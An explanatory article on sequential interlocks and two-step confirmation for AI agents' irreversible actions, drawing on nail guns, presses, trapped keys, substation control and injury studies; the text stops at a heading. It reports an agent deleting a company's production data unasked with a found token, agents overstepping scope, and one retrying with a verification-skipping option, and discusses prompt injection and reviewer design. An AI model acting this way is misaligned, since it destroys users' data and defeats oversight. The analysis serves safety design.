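# Sequential interlocks and two-step activation for irreversible actions by AI agents

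## Irreversible actions and the purpose of a second step

A sequential interlock is a safety mechanism that allows a dangerous action only after separate steps are completed in a fixed order. Two-step activation is its simplest form, in which one step requests or prepares the action and another releases it. For example, an automatic car will not shift out of Park until the driver presses the brake pedal. AI models now operate computer systems on behalf of people, and some of their actions, such as paying an invoice, deleting a database or releasing new software to customers, can cause permanent loss. Software designers have begun to add a second step before such actions. Whether that step prevents harm depends on what went wrong before it and whether the same fault can affect both steps.

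### Agents and tool calls

An agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a program the model can request, such as one that edits files or runs commands. A tool call is one such request, such as "delete this volume" or "pay this invoice". *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the cycle. A developer lists the available operations and the form each request must take. The model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and software outside the model runs the operation and returns the result. The model then makes another request or finishes.

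A gate is software outside the model that holds a requested tool call until a stated condition is true. Who can install one depends on where the tool runs. Most tools run in the developer's own application, which can check the condition before running them. A few, such as Anthropic's web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer usually sees the request only after the operation has finished.

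In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live customer data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS kept the data on a storage volume (in effect a rented disk) at the hosting company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, identified the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the incident began with an error in staging, a separate copy of the system for tests.

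Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Giving the hosting company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent chose deletion as a step toward fixing an unrelated problem. On the user's machine, the agent found an API token, a string of characters that authorizes the sender of a request to act for a Railway account. This one gave access to everything in the account. The agent then ran a command that sent a single web request containing the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume at once.

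A gate could have held the model's request on the user's machine, before the command ran, or at Railway, before the volume was deleted. Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but it gave no such window to programs that sent the same instruction directly.

### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give as examples a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup. They distinguish the agent's own state from the state of the world. Software can always cut the agent's working record back to an earlier point, but this does not recover the money or the data. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model cannot reduce the cost of undoing such an action, and that only different tools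 or a plan that leaves the irreversible step until last can do so. A better model may still take fewer wrong actions.

The same action can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. Programmers usually use version control programs such as Git, which store every version of their work that they record, or "commit". If an agent deletes a committed file, its user can restore it with one command, but if the file was never committed, the deletion destroys the only copy.

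*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to write it back without another person's help. Outsiders must not have seen the changed state or acted on it, since deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments on small test cases show that an undo can appear to work without fully restoring the earlier state. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text, but it also erased a colleague's work in all four test files where the colleague had edited another paragraph after the agent's change. Git's documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases, but when a merge of two lines of work was pending, it restored the files and lost Git's record of the merge. Reopening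 a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. They chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results show that an undo command can fail, but not how often.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on when someone tries to reverse it and what authority they have. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted by programs would also stay recoverable for 48 hours, so the same request can now be reversed, but only within two days. Railway also recovered the PocketOS database, although Crane had reported that the backups were deleted along with it. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS had meanwhile begun to rebuild its records by hand, so the loss was close to irreversible for PocketOS but not for Railway. Reversibility is a matter of degree (researchers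 have proposed formal classes for it), and a longer undo window can sometimes serve the same purpose as a second step.

### Interlocks, warnings and instructions

An interlock makes an action impossible until stated conditions hold. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, defines one as a device meant to "prevent the operation of hazardous machine functions under specified conditions", generally while a guard is open. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* gives the example of a microwave oven, where opening the door cuts the power. A sticker advising people to switch off the oven first would not prevent them from opening the door with the power on.

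Many safeguards for agents are only text and can't block an action by themselves. An instruction such as "never touch production data" is part of the model's input, and it doesn't prevent a deletion if the model requests one anyway. Tool labels are similar. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools, a supplier can label a tool as read-only or destructive. The project behind the standard warned that these labels are only hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A dishonest supplier can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so guarantees have to come from controls such as network restrictions or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. A label becomes part of an interlock only when other software reads it and blocks the action. The project's documentation also advises that a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse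 a tool call, a word that marks a recommendation in technical standards.

A confirmation prompt asks a person to approve a named action before it runs. It acts as an interlock on the agent, whose call cannot run until someone clicks, but the person sees a warning that they can dismiss in a second.

People also get around real interlocks. The machinery standard uses the term "defeat" for disabling or bypassing an interlock by hand or with everyday objects such as coins and adhesive tape. Norman describes operators who tied down the dead man's switch, a spring-loaded control that stops a machine when its operator lets go, and observes that many people disable such devices when they are a nuisance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case in software, in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped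 verification. If the agent can set that option itself, the check is only a warning.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

The same post explains how Anthropic automated approvals in Claude Code, its coding agent, and distinguishes four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An overeager agent works toward the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. For example, a user at Anthropic asked an agent to clean up old Git branches, which are separate lines of work. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

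An agent can also make an honest mistake about scope, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. When another user said "cancel my job", an agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. The PocketOS deletion seems to combine overeager help with this kind of mistake.

In a prompt injection, an attacker deliberately plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A misaligned model might also pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release.

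Each cause requires a different check at the second step. To stop overeager help, the reviewer has to know what the user authorised, which is often less than what would serve the user's goal. To catch a mistake about scope, the check has to use fresh information about the target. If the agent has mistaken a production volume for a test volume, asking it to confirm adds nothing, because its answer will be based on the same error.

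Instructions planted in a file or page can mislead an agent, so the reviewer should not read the same text. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks tool calls, therefore receives the user's messages and the calls themselves but not the files and pages that the agent has read. The drawback is that if the agent names a job for deletion, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a real search or made it up. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. This would matter most with an agent that had its own goal, because it would have a reason to mislead the reviewer and to complete any second step it had access to.

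### Slips and mistakes

Researchers who study human error also distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is an action the person did not intend. In Norman's example, someone pours milk into a cup of coffee and then puts the cup in the refrigerator. A mistake is an intended action that follows from a wrong plan, as when someone calculated an airliner's fuel in pounds instead of kilograms and the aircraft later had to make an emergency landing. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, classes pressing the wrong button as a slip and advises that training cannot eliminate slips but better design can make them less likely.

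A second step works well against slips, because someone who hits one button by accident will rarely hit the next one in the sequence too. The order of steps can also prevent lapses of memory. Many cash machines return the card before they pay out, because people seldom leave without the money they came for.

Mistakes are harder for a second step to catch. A person who has decided to delete the wrong volume will confirm the deletion as part of the job. The step has to add something the plan lacked, such as the name of the customer whose data is on the volume, time for somebody to notice the error, or another person's judgement.

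Practice can also weaken the protection against slips. Norman notes that skilled people slip more often than novices, because they carry out familiar sequences without much attention. Someone who confirms dozens of deletions a day may begin to request and confirm each one in a single movement.

The agent errors described above are mistakes by Norman's test, because the agent issued the commands it intended to issue but its plan was wrong. A wrongly copied volume identifier would be closer to a slip, and repeating the identifier from a separate source might catch it. A second step is a weak defence against the other errors when the same agent performs it using the same information.

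### The arithmetic of two steps

The chance of a wrongful activation is a product of two probabilities:

P(wrongful activation) = P(step one goes wrong) × P(step two follows, given that step one went wrong)

Suppose step one goes wrong once in 100 times. If step two also goes wrong once in 100 times, independently of step one, both go wrong together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If step two instead goes wrong in 97% of the cases where step one does, the probability is 0.01 × 0.97, or about 1 in 103, and the second step stops only three of every 100 errors made at step one.

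In many real pairs of steps, some errors share a cause, such as a false belief about the target. Let c be the share of step-one errors whose cause also leads the agent to complete step two. For the remaining errors, suppose the agent wrongly completes step two independently once in 100 times. The probability that step two follows a step-one error is then c + (1 − c) × 0.01.

| Errors with a shared cause (c) | Step two follows | Wrongful activation |
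|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 2% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 11% | about 1 in 920 |
| 50% | about 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 97% | about 97% | about 1 in 103 |

If one error in a hundred has a cause shared by both steps, the risk is double what it would be with independent steps. If one in ten does, the risk is about eleven times as high. Engineers call this common cause failure, and the ISO standard on machine interlocks includes measures against it. The difference in the number of wrongful activations grows with use. At 10,000 requests a week, there would be about one wrongful activation a week with independent steps and about 97 in the worst row of the table.

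The formula covers a single attempt, but agents can retry. If a check lets a bad request through one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries five times has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of getting at least one through.

The 97% in the example matches an approval rate that researchers measured among users of a coding agent, and Anthropic reports 93% for Claude Code. Neither figure can go directly into the formula, because most prompts concern harmless actions. Suppose users approve 930 of 1,000 prompts and refuse 70, and ten of the 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. The 70 refusals could include all ten dangerous actions or none of them. To measure how often reviewers approve dangerous actions, someone has to identify the dangerous requests independently, or plant some, and count how many the reviewers approve.

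## How sequential triggers and industrial interlocks work

In machines, the second step usually depends on a physical fact that a single error is unlikely to produce, such as where a tool is resting, where the operator's hands are or whether a circuit breaker is open. The nail gun, one of the simplest examples, has two controls, which manufacturers combine in four ways.

### Four nail gun triggers

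One control is the finger trigger. The other is a safety tip on the gun's nose, which slides back when the worker pushes the gun against a surface. NIOSH and OSHA's *Nail Gun Safety*, a guide from the US institute for workplace safety research and the US workplace regulator, describes the four trigger types. All of them need the nose down and the trigger squeezed at the same time. They differ in the order they accept and in what the worker must release before the next nail:

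- A full sequential trigger fires when the worker pushes the nose down first and then squeezes. The worker must release both controls before firing a second nail.
- A single sequential trigger needs the same order, but the worker releases only the trigger before the second nail. The nose can stay on the wood.
- A single actuation trigger fires the first nail in either order. The worker then has to release the trigger and squeeze it again.
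- A contact trigger also fires in either order, and the worker can keep squeezing. Another nail fires each time the nose goes down. Carpenters use this for "bump firing", in which they bounce the gun along the wood.

Each type works as a small state machine, a device whose response to an input depends on its current state. The nose is up or down and the trigger is free or squeezed, so there are four combinations, and a nail can fire only when the tool enters the one where both controls are engaged. This happens when the worker squeezes the trigger while the nose is down, or when the nose goes down while the trigger is already squeezed. Sequential triggers fire only in the first case. The single actuation and full sequential types also need a simple memory to register what the worker has released since the last nail.

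The table follows three events through all four types. In the last two, the worker is still squeezing the trigger.

| Trigger | Deliberate nail: nose down, then squeeze | Gun knocks against a leg | Recoil brings the nose back onto the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequential | One nail | No nail | No second nail |
| Single sequential | One nail | No nail | No second nail |
| Single actuation | One nail | One nail | No second nail |
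| Contact | One nail | A nail at every knock | A second nail |

Accidental knocks are a common hazard because of how people carry the tool. A framing nail gun can weigh 8 pounds, and NIOSH and OSHA observe that workers tend to keep a finger on the trigger because a full four-finger grip is more natural. If the nose then hits a leg on a ladder or a colleague in a doorway, the trigger and the safety tip are both pressed. The safety tip responds to pressure from any surface, so it offers no protection when it is pressed against a person. A single actuation trigger must be released after each nail, so a knock fires a nail only if the worker has let go and squeezed again since the previous one.

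In a double fire, the gun recoils after driving a nail, and its nose lifts off the wood and touches it again before the worker releases the trigger. This fires a second nail, which NIOSH and OSHA say can come faster than the user can react. Double fires are especially likely with new workers, who may push hard against the recoil, and in tight spaces, where the gun has no room to kick back. Staff at CPSC, the US consumer safety regulator, add that the second nail can ricochet off the first.

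The single sequential trigger prevents a double fire because it does not fire when the nose goes down last. The single actuation trigger can fire in that order, but it requires a fresh squeeze for every nail, which is why it is safe in the recoil column and unsafe in the knock column.

The full and single sequential types give the same result in all three events. They differ when a worker leaves the nose on the wood, slides the gun along and squeezes again. The single sequential trigger then fires, even if the squeeze was accidental, while the full one doesn't. NIOSH and OSHA recommend the full type as the safest. Howard, Branche and Earnest (2016), in *The New ANSI Nail Gun Standard is a Lost Opportunity for Safety*, trace the sequential trigger to a 1972 patent application and regard the fixed sequence, nose first and then trigger, as the key feature in preventing injuries and misfires.

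Buyers can't rely on a trigger's name to know how it works. Some manufacturers sell single actuation triggers as "single sequential", although a bump can fire the first nail. A Harbor Freight Tools manual describes a "Sequential Trip" mechanism but warns that, with the trigger pulled, the gun fires whenever its nose touches a surface, which makes it a contact trigger. Buyers can find out what a tool does by reading what fires each nail and what the user has to release.

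### Two-hand controls on presses

A mechanical power press shapes metal by closing a die on it, and an operator whose hand is still in the die can lose it. OSHA's *Mechanical power presses*, a US regulation, allows employers to protect operators with a pair of buttons that must be pressed at the same time, one with each hand, which keeps both hands out of the die.

The operator can press the two buttons in either order, but the control circuit checks that the presses are nearly simultaneous. In a letter, OSHA (1992) allowed only "a small fraction of a second" between them. Rockford Systems' *Mechanical Power Press Safety* gives the limit as half a second.

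The timing limit matters because an operator who wants a free hand may tie one button down. OSHA's letter explains that the press then becomes inoperable, since the operator can no longer start pressing both buttons together. The reset rule is an "antirepeat" feature, which J. J. Keller's *Mechanical power presses* defines as limiting the press to one stroke even if the operator keeps holding the controls. The operator must release all the controls before another stroke, so a tied button also stops the press from running again. The timing limit also stops an operator who props one button down for a single stroke and reaches in with the free hand.

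Press controls manufactured and installed since 31 August 1971 must also apply the reset rule to interrupted strokes. If an operator releases one button mid-stroke and the press stops, pressing that button again must not restart the press while the other button is still down. Every operator must first release every hand control.

Not every two-hand device has all these features. ISSA's *Two-hand controls* (2020), a flyer from an international association's machine safety section, lists the three types of device in the international standard. All three require both hands. Type II also requires the operator to release both buttons before the next signal, and Type III adds the requirement to press them at nearly the same time. A designer may leave both features out of Type I, but only after a careful risk assessment.

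The ISO standard also has separate clauses on less obvious forms of cheating: operating both buttons with one hand, with the hand and elbow of the same arm, with the forearms, or with one hand and another part of the body. Even a device that resists all of these protects only its user (ISO, 2019), and a colleague can still have a hand in the die. For presses that need several operators, the US regulation therefore requires a separate pair of controls for each operator, and the press moves only when all the operators press their controls together.

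The buttons must also be far enough away that the operator cannot let go and reach the die in time. The US regulation calculates the minimum distance as

D = 63 inches per second × T

where 63 inches per second is the assumed speed of a hand. For a press that can stop in mid-stroke, T is its stopping time. If it stops in a quarter of a second, the buttons must be more than 15.75 inches (40 cm) from the die. ISSA uses practically the same hand speed but adds at least 250 mm unless the buttons have covers, which would bring the total in this example to 65 cm.

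A press with a full revolution clutch completes its stroke once it has started. OSHA's *Two-Hand Trips* explains that the operator of such a press only has to press the buttons, whereas a two-hand control has to be held down. Letting go doesn't stop the stroke, so T becomes the longest time the press can take to close. With the simplest clutch, this is one and a half turns of the crankshaft. At 60 turns a minute, T is 1.5 seconds and the minimum distance rises to 94.5 inches (2.4 metres). When an action can't be stopped after it begins, all the protection has to come from the conditions for starting it.

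The regulation requires a further step for continuous running, in which one start command produces many strokes. The operator must turn the selector to "Continuous" and also take another action or make another decision before the start buttons will work in that mode.

### Trapped keys

Electricians who service high-voltage equipment must cut the power before opening the cabinet and close the cabinet before restoring the power. A trapped-key interlock enforces this order with locks. *Key Interlock Operation* (2019), a white paper from the manufacturer Kirk Key Interlock Company, explains that an ordinary lock may release its key in any position, but an interlock holds the key until the bolt is in one particular position. Whoever has the key therefore knows what state the equipment is locked in.

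In the simplest arrangement, one key serves a circuit breaker and the door of the cabinet behind it. During normal operation, the breaker is closed, current flows and the key is trapped in the breaker's lock. The electrician opens the breaker and turns the key, which pushes out a bolt that holds the breaker open. The key can be removed only when the bolt is out. It then unlocks the cabinet door and stays trapped there while the door is open, so nobody can take it back to the breaker and restore the power. Afterwards the electrician closes and locks the door, removes the key and returns it to the breaker.

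With this arrangement, a colleague could still close the door while the electrician is inside the enclosure, take the key and switch the power back on. Kirk Key Interlock Company describes a door lock with a second key that comes free only after the door is open. The electrician keeps this second key in a pocket, and the door cannot lock until the key is back in place.

When a cabinet has several sources of power, designers use a transfer block, a lock with several cylinders and no bolt. For example, the block may release the door key only after the electrician inserts keys from three breakers. The interlock covers only the sources the designer included. If a fourth breaker also feeds the cabinet and has no lock, the electrician can follow the sequence correctly and still be exposed to live equipment.

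These interlocks depend on limiting the number of keys. Manufacturers give matching locks their own combination and track the numbers for each site so that unrelated locks do not accidentally share a key. A spare key is more dangerous here than a duplicate of an ordinary key because it lets someone unlock the cabinet door and the breaker at the same time. Kirk Key Interlock Company advises customers to destroy spare keys or have authorised staff keep them away from operators. ISO's 2018 specification for these systems, which it withdrew in 2025, also covered how keys are reproduced.

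### Select-before-operate in electrical substations

Operators in a control room switch breakers in distant substations by sending messages to them. A message has no physical key, so the equipment has to establish by other means that the command is meant for this breaker and is still current. The usual method is select-before-operate. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, defines it as an exchange between a client, such as the control-room computer, and a server, the device that controls the breaker. In its fullest version the exchange runs as follows:

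1. The operator chooses a breaker on the display. The client sends a select request that names the breaker and the intended action, for example "open".
2. The server checks the request. NettedAutomation's *IEC 61850 Control Model* (2013) points out that a server which already knows the intended action can compare it with the station's interlocking rules and refuse at this stage. A time stamp also lets it reject a request that is too old.
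3. If the server accepts, it reserves the breaker for this client and starts a timer. The operator receives confirmation of which breaker is selected.
4. The operator sends the operate command before the timer runs out.
5. The server moves the breaker and monitors its position.
6. The server reports the result and ends the reservation.

The third step also prevents two people from working on the same breaker at once. According to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*, only the client that selected a breaker can change its state, and other clients' requests receive a negative response. The power industry use case *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning* adds that an operator selects and closes one breaker before selecting the next.

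The server has to match each operate message to its select message. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, the documentation of a control-room program, requires all messages in a sequence to carry the same originator and control number. The control number runs from 0 to 255 and then has to repeat, so an old message could eventually match a new sequence if the number were the only check.

The fifth and sixth steps belong to what the standard calls "enhanced security". *Lessons Learned in Implementing IEC 61850 Communications Solutions* (Mahoney, Coyne and Waldron, 2019) explains that with normal security, the client counts a command as successful once the server has accepted it. With enhanced security, the server waits for the breaker's status to change and reports an error if this does not happen within a set time. The name is misleading because the feature has nothing to do with protection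 against hackers, and NettedAutomation's *What is "Control with Enhanced Security"?* (2015) suggests "Control with Confirmed Feedback" instead.

ABB's manual *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC* shows the messages for a successful close. After the operate command, the reported position changes to 00 while the breaker is between open and closed, then to 10 when it is closed. The termination message follows, and the device cancels the selection, so another command needs a new select. An ABB *Application manual* gives this full version as the normal setting for breakers, disconnectors and grounding switches.

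The termination message can also delay the next command. NettedAutomation describes a breaker whose spring drive has to recharge after the breaker trips. The breaker opens at once and reports its new position, but it sends the termination message only when the spring is ready. It accepts no new command until then.

DNP3, another protocol for controlling remote equipment, has a simpler version. Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* describes a select message that only arms an output and a matching operate message that activates it. Rockwell's controllers cancel the select if the operate does not arrive within a time limit, which is 10 seconds by default, according to the company's *Application Layer settings*. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) notes that the operate must be the very next request after the select, and that a remote unit can handle only one such pair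 at a time.

Both protocols also allow commands that skip the first step. DNP3 has a "direct operate" command, which acts immediately without an earlier select. IEC 61850 has direct control, which, according to the WinCC OA documentation, cannot prevent conflicts when several clients send commands simultaneously. Select-before-operate is therefore an interlock only on equipment that refuses direct commands. If the equipment accepts both, the sender can choose whether to select first.

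### Order, reset, binding, expiry and feedback

These devices share five properties, though no mechanical device has all five in full. Order means the steps work only in a fixed sequence. Reset means the user must release and repeat the steps before the next action. Binding ties an approval to one action and one target, expiry cancels an approval that isn't used in time, and feedback reports what actually happened.

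| Property | Sequential nail gun trigger | Two-hand press control | Trapped keys | Select-before-operate, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Nose, then trigger | None, both buttons together | Breaker, then door | Select, then operate |
| Reset | Release the trigger, or both controls | Release both buttons | Return the key | Select again |
| Binding | None | Wiring to one press | Key fits only matching locks | Breaker, action, client and number |
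| Expiry | Only on some tools | Fraction of a second between presses | None | Timer after the select |
| Feedback | None | Brake monitor on some presses | Key comes free only in a known position | Report of the final position |

Requiring a fixed order helps prevent accidental activation by controlling which movement comes last. That last movement is the commit, the moment when a prepared action takes effect. On a nail gun with a contact trigger, the commit can be a bump against a leg, whereas a sequential trigger always requires a final squeeze of the finger, which is more likely to be deliberate. A fixed order also keeps people from skipping a precaution, as when an electrician has to open the breaker to get the key to the cabinet.

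Reset prevents one decision from causing several actions. In a double fire, the worker meant to drive one nail but was still squeezing the trigger when the nail gun's nose came back down. The amount of reset also affects how fast people can work, since bump firing is quick because the worker never releases the trigger.

Binding prevents somebody from using an approval for a different action or target. The select message for breaker 14 cannot release breaker 15, and a client that selected "open" cannot follow it with "close". Mahoney and colleagues list the errors that a server can return in such cases, including "object-not-selected", "inconsistent-parameters" and "locked-by-other-client". The nail gun has no binding, because pressing its nose against any surface enables the trigger.

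Expiry prevents an old approval from taking effect after conditions have changed. An operator might select a breaker, answer the telephone and return twenty minutes later to a network in a different state. The protection depends on the timer's setting. Rockwell's controllers accept any value from 1 to 65,535 seconds (more than 18 hours).

Nail guns are starting to get this property too. ISO's *Hand-held portable power tools* (2022) lists "contact actuation with automatic reversion" as a separate trigger mode. Such a tool leaves contact mode if the worker holds the trigger too long without driving a nail. ISO's *Hand-held non-electric power tools* (2026), a draft standard that went out for comment in May, would limit this time-out to 5 seconds. A worker who bump fires quickly would hardly notice the time-out, but a gun carried across a site with the trigger held would no longer be ready to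 fire.

An approval should have a time limit only if its expiry leaves the equipment in a safe state. A breaker command can have one because the breaker doesn't operate if the selection expires. When an electrician is working in a cabinet, however, the approval keeps the power off. If it expired after ten minutes, somebody could switch the power on while the electrician was still working, so trapped keys stay valid until a person returns them.

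Feedback prevents people from acting on a false belief about the result. An operator who thinks a breaker has opened may send a crew to a line that is still live, and one who thinks a command failed may send it again. Feedback comes too late to stop the first action, but it can block the next. The US press regulation, for example, requires a brake monitor in some cases. The monitor checks the brake on every stroke and prevents another stroke if the press's stopping time has become too long for the distance between the buttons and the die.

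Feedback can be wrong. Mahoney and colleagues describe a "time-limit-over" error, which means the server accepted the command but did not see the status change. They explain that this may happen because an engineer linked the command to the wrong status value during configuration. In that case, the breaker could have moved even though the report indicates a failure.

### The right sequence on the wrong target

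An operator can satisfy all five properties and still switch the wrong breaker. Suppose a crew needs breaker 41 open, but the operator believes the job is on breaker 14. The operator selects 14, and the display confirms the selection. The operate command follows within ten seconds, from the same client and with the same number. Breaker 14 opens, the server correctly reports that it has opened, and the customers on that line lose power. The equipment will still require a complete new sequence before the operator can open another breaker.

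If the operator had meant 41 but clicked on 14 by accident, the confirmation could have helped, because the display would have shown an unexpected number before anything moved. Reading the target back exposes this kind of slip but not a mistake, because an operator with a wrong belief sees the number they expected.

The nail gun has the same limit. NIOSH and OSHA list several dangers that occur with every trigger type, including the full sequential one. A nail can pass through a board into the hand holding it, bounce off a knot or a metal bracket, or miss the edge of the wood and fly off. These accidents can happen even when the worker presses the nose down, squeezes the trigger and fires exactly one nail, as intended. Similarly, the two buttons on a press indicate the position of only the operator's hands.

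Trapped keys do somewhat better, because each key physically fits only its own cabinet, whatever the electrician believes. An electrician who opens the wrong breaker gets a key that does not fit the cabinet they meant to work on, so they cannot reach its live equipment by mistake. However, the system does not stop them from opening the wrong breaker, and whatever that breaker supplied has already lost power by the time they find that the key does not fit.

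The interlocking check in a substation also uses information that the operator did not supply. It can block a command to open breaker 14 if the rules forbid this in the current state of the network. If opening breaker 14 is electrically safe, the check allows it even when the crew needed a different breaker, because nothing in the request shows which one they needed. Similarly, the PocketOS agent meant to delete the volume it named, so a select, a matching operate and an accurate report would not have prevented the deletion.

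To catch this error, a person or system has to compare the target with a separate record of what the job requires. Control rooms have such records. In the commissioning use case, a control engineer authorises work through switching schedules and safety documents. An operator who checks the selected number against the schedule would see 41 on the schedule and 14 on the display. This works only if the operator consults the schedule again at that point and whoever wrote it did not make the same mistake.

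## What injury and workplace records show

The design of a sequential trigger shows which accidents it can prevent, but not how often those accidents happen or whether people will accept the extra step. Nail guns are a good test case because carpenters do similar work with contact and sequential triggers, and researchers have compared injuries with the two types over several years.

### Injury rates with each trigger

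The main comparison of nail gun triggers comes from two union carpentry schools in and near St. Louis. *Musculoskeletal Concerns Do Not Justify Failure to Use Safer Sequential Trigger* (Lipscomb, Nolan and Patterson, 2015) draws on 2,552 anonymous questionnaires collected from apprentices between 2010 and 2013. Two experienced carpenters visited the classrooms, and 95% of the apprentices they approached took part. The apprentices reported their nail gun injuries and estimated their weekly hours with each type of trigger. The comparison uses the 743 questionnaires that included those hours.

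| Group | Hours of tool use | Injuries | Injuries per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact trigger | 325,420 | 52 | 1.6 |
| Sequential trigger | 362,008 | 32 | 0.9 |
| No training | 105,412 | 23 | 2.2 |
| Some training | 582,016 | 61 | 1.0 |

The rate is the number of injuries divided by the hours of use, multiplied by 10,000 to make it easier to read:

Contact trigger: 52 ÷ 325,420 × 10,000 = 1.60

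Sequential trigger: 32 ÷ 362,008 × 10,000 = 0.88

Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rate ratio of 1.8, so apprentices had 80% more injuries per hour with contact triggers. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from 1.2 to 2.8. The difference is about one extra injury for every 14,000 hours of nailing.

Experience could distort this comparison. Apprentices in their first year in the union had 2.1 injuries per 10,000 hours, compared with 0.8 for those with at least two years, and some contractors let apprentices use only sequential triggers. Lipscomb and colleagues used a statistical model to compare the triggers among apprentices with the same training and time in the union. The ratio fell only slightly, to 1.7, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.6.

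In the same model, apprentices with some training had 40% fewer injuries per hour than untrained apprentices with the same trigger and time in the union. The ratio of 1.7 means apprentices with sequential triggers had about 41% fewer than those with contact triggers, so training and sequential triggers seem to protect an individual carpenter about equally well.

Across a whole workforce, the benefit also depends on how many people still lack each measure. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2010), in *Continued progress in the prevention of nail gun injuries among apprentice carpenters*, surveyed 464 apprentices at the same schools in 2008. They estimated that replacing every contact trigger would prevent 30% of injuries, while training everyone beforehand would prevent 9.2%. Their formula is

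share prevented = P × (RR − 1) ÷ [P × (RR − 1) + 1]

where P is the share of hours with the risk factor and RR is the rate ratio. Apprentices used contact triggers for 39% of their hours, and the adjusted ratio that year was 2.1. This gives 0.39 × 1.1 = 0.43, and 0.43 ÷ 1.43 is 30%. Only about 10% of the hours were untrained, so further training had fewer injuries left to prevent.

The 2008 figures are weak evidence on their own because they include only 18 injuries. The interval for the trigger ratio runs from 0.77 to 5.5, so there may be no true difference. However, the injury rate was about twice as high with contact triggers as with sequential triggers in every year from 2005 to 2008. The overall rate fell by 55% over that period as sequential triggers and training became more common. It fell among users of each trigger type, so the change of trigger can explain only part of the decline.

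Lipscomb and colleagues did not assign triggers at random because they considered a randomised trial unfeasible, since contractors buy the tools and apprentices often change employers. Contractors who choose sequential triggers may also run safer sites, which would exaggerate the triggers' effect. The work could also differ, as some apprentices used contact triggers to nail panels and sequential ones to build frames. But apprentices had to identify their own triggers, and random mix-ups would make the two injury rates look more alike than they are.

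Self-reports depend on memory, but most of these injuries would not have appeared in official records. Of the 119 apprentices in the 2010 to 2013 surveys who had been injured in the previous year, 79% had not reported the injury as work-related.

### Serious accidents

About 70% of those 119 apprentices did not seek medical care. *Serious Injury and Fatality Investigations Involving Pneumatic Nail Guns, 1985-2012* (Lowe, Albers and colleagues, 2016) reviewed more serious cases, 258 accidents that US workplace safety authorities had investigated. Three researchers independently read a summary of each accident and judged whether a full sequential trigger would have prevented it. After discussing their disagreements, they concluded that it would have prevented 53.5% of the accidents and probably another 17.2%. They judged that it would have made no difference in 19.5%, and the remaining summaries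 had too little detail to judge.

Only 30.3% of the accidents happened while the operator was driving a nail on purpose. In nearly half of all cases, the gun's nose touched someone's body and fired a single nail. In one case, a business owner turned around holding a nail gun, an employee backed into it, and the gun shot a nail into the employee's lower back. Slips, trips and falls contributed to 13.6% of the accidents, and the researchers judged that a full sequential trigger would have prevented all of these. In 22% of cases, the victim was a co-worker or bystander.

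A carpenter standing on a ladder fired a nail through a floor joist toward himself. The nail missed a second board that should have stopped it and punctured his heart. A different trigger would not have helped, because his error, like the agent errors described earlier, was a mistake rather than a slip. An agent's supervisor therefore can't use the 53% to 71% range to estimate how many bad actions a second step would prevent.

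The range is also higher than the 41% reduction in the apprentice data, partly because the accidents are different. Hands and fingers account for 7% of the injuries in the review, but 58% of the work-related nail gun injuries that US emergency departments treated between 2001 and 2005. Many hand injuries may come from nails fired deliberately that pass through the wood, and no trigger prevents those injuries.

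The methods also differ. The apprentice surveys compare injuries among people who used each trigger, whereas Lowe and colleagues had to judge what would have happened with another trigger. All three researchers worked at NIOSH, which recommends the full sequential type. Still, relying on summaries may have led them to undercount preventable accidents. When they obtained 15 full investigation reports, they were able to classify seven cases that had been unclear, six of them as preventable.

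The review has no record of hours worked, so it can't give injury rates. About three quarters of the cases come from California, which requires employers to report even a single serious injury.

The official cause codes give little sign that the trigger mattered. Investigators had to choose one "human factor" for each accident, and they most often chose misjudgement of a hazardous situation (36.6% of cases). They chose a lack of engineering controls in only about 1% of cases. A safety manager who relied on these codes would probably tell carpenters to be more careful instead of replacing their triggers.

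### The objection about speed

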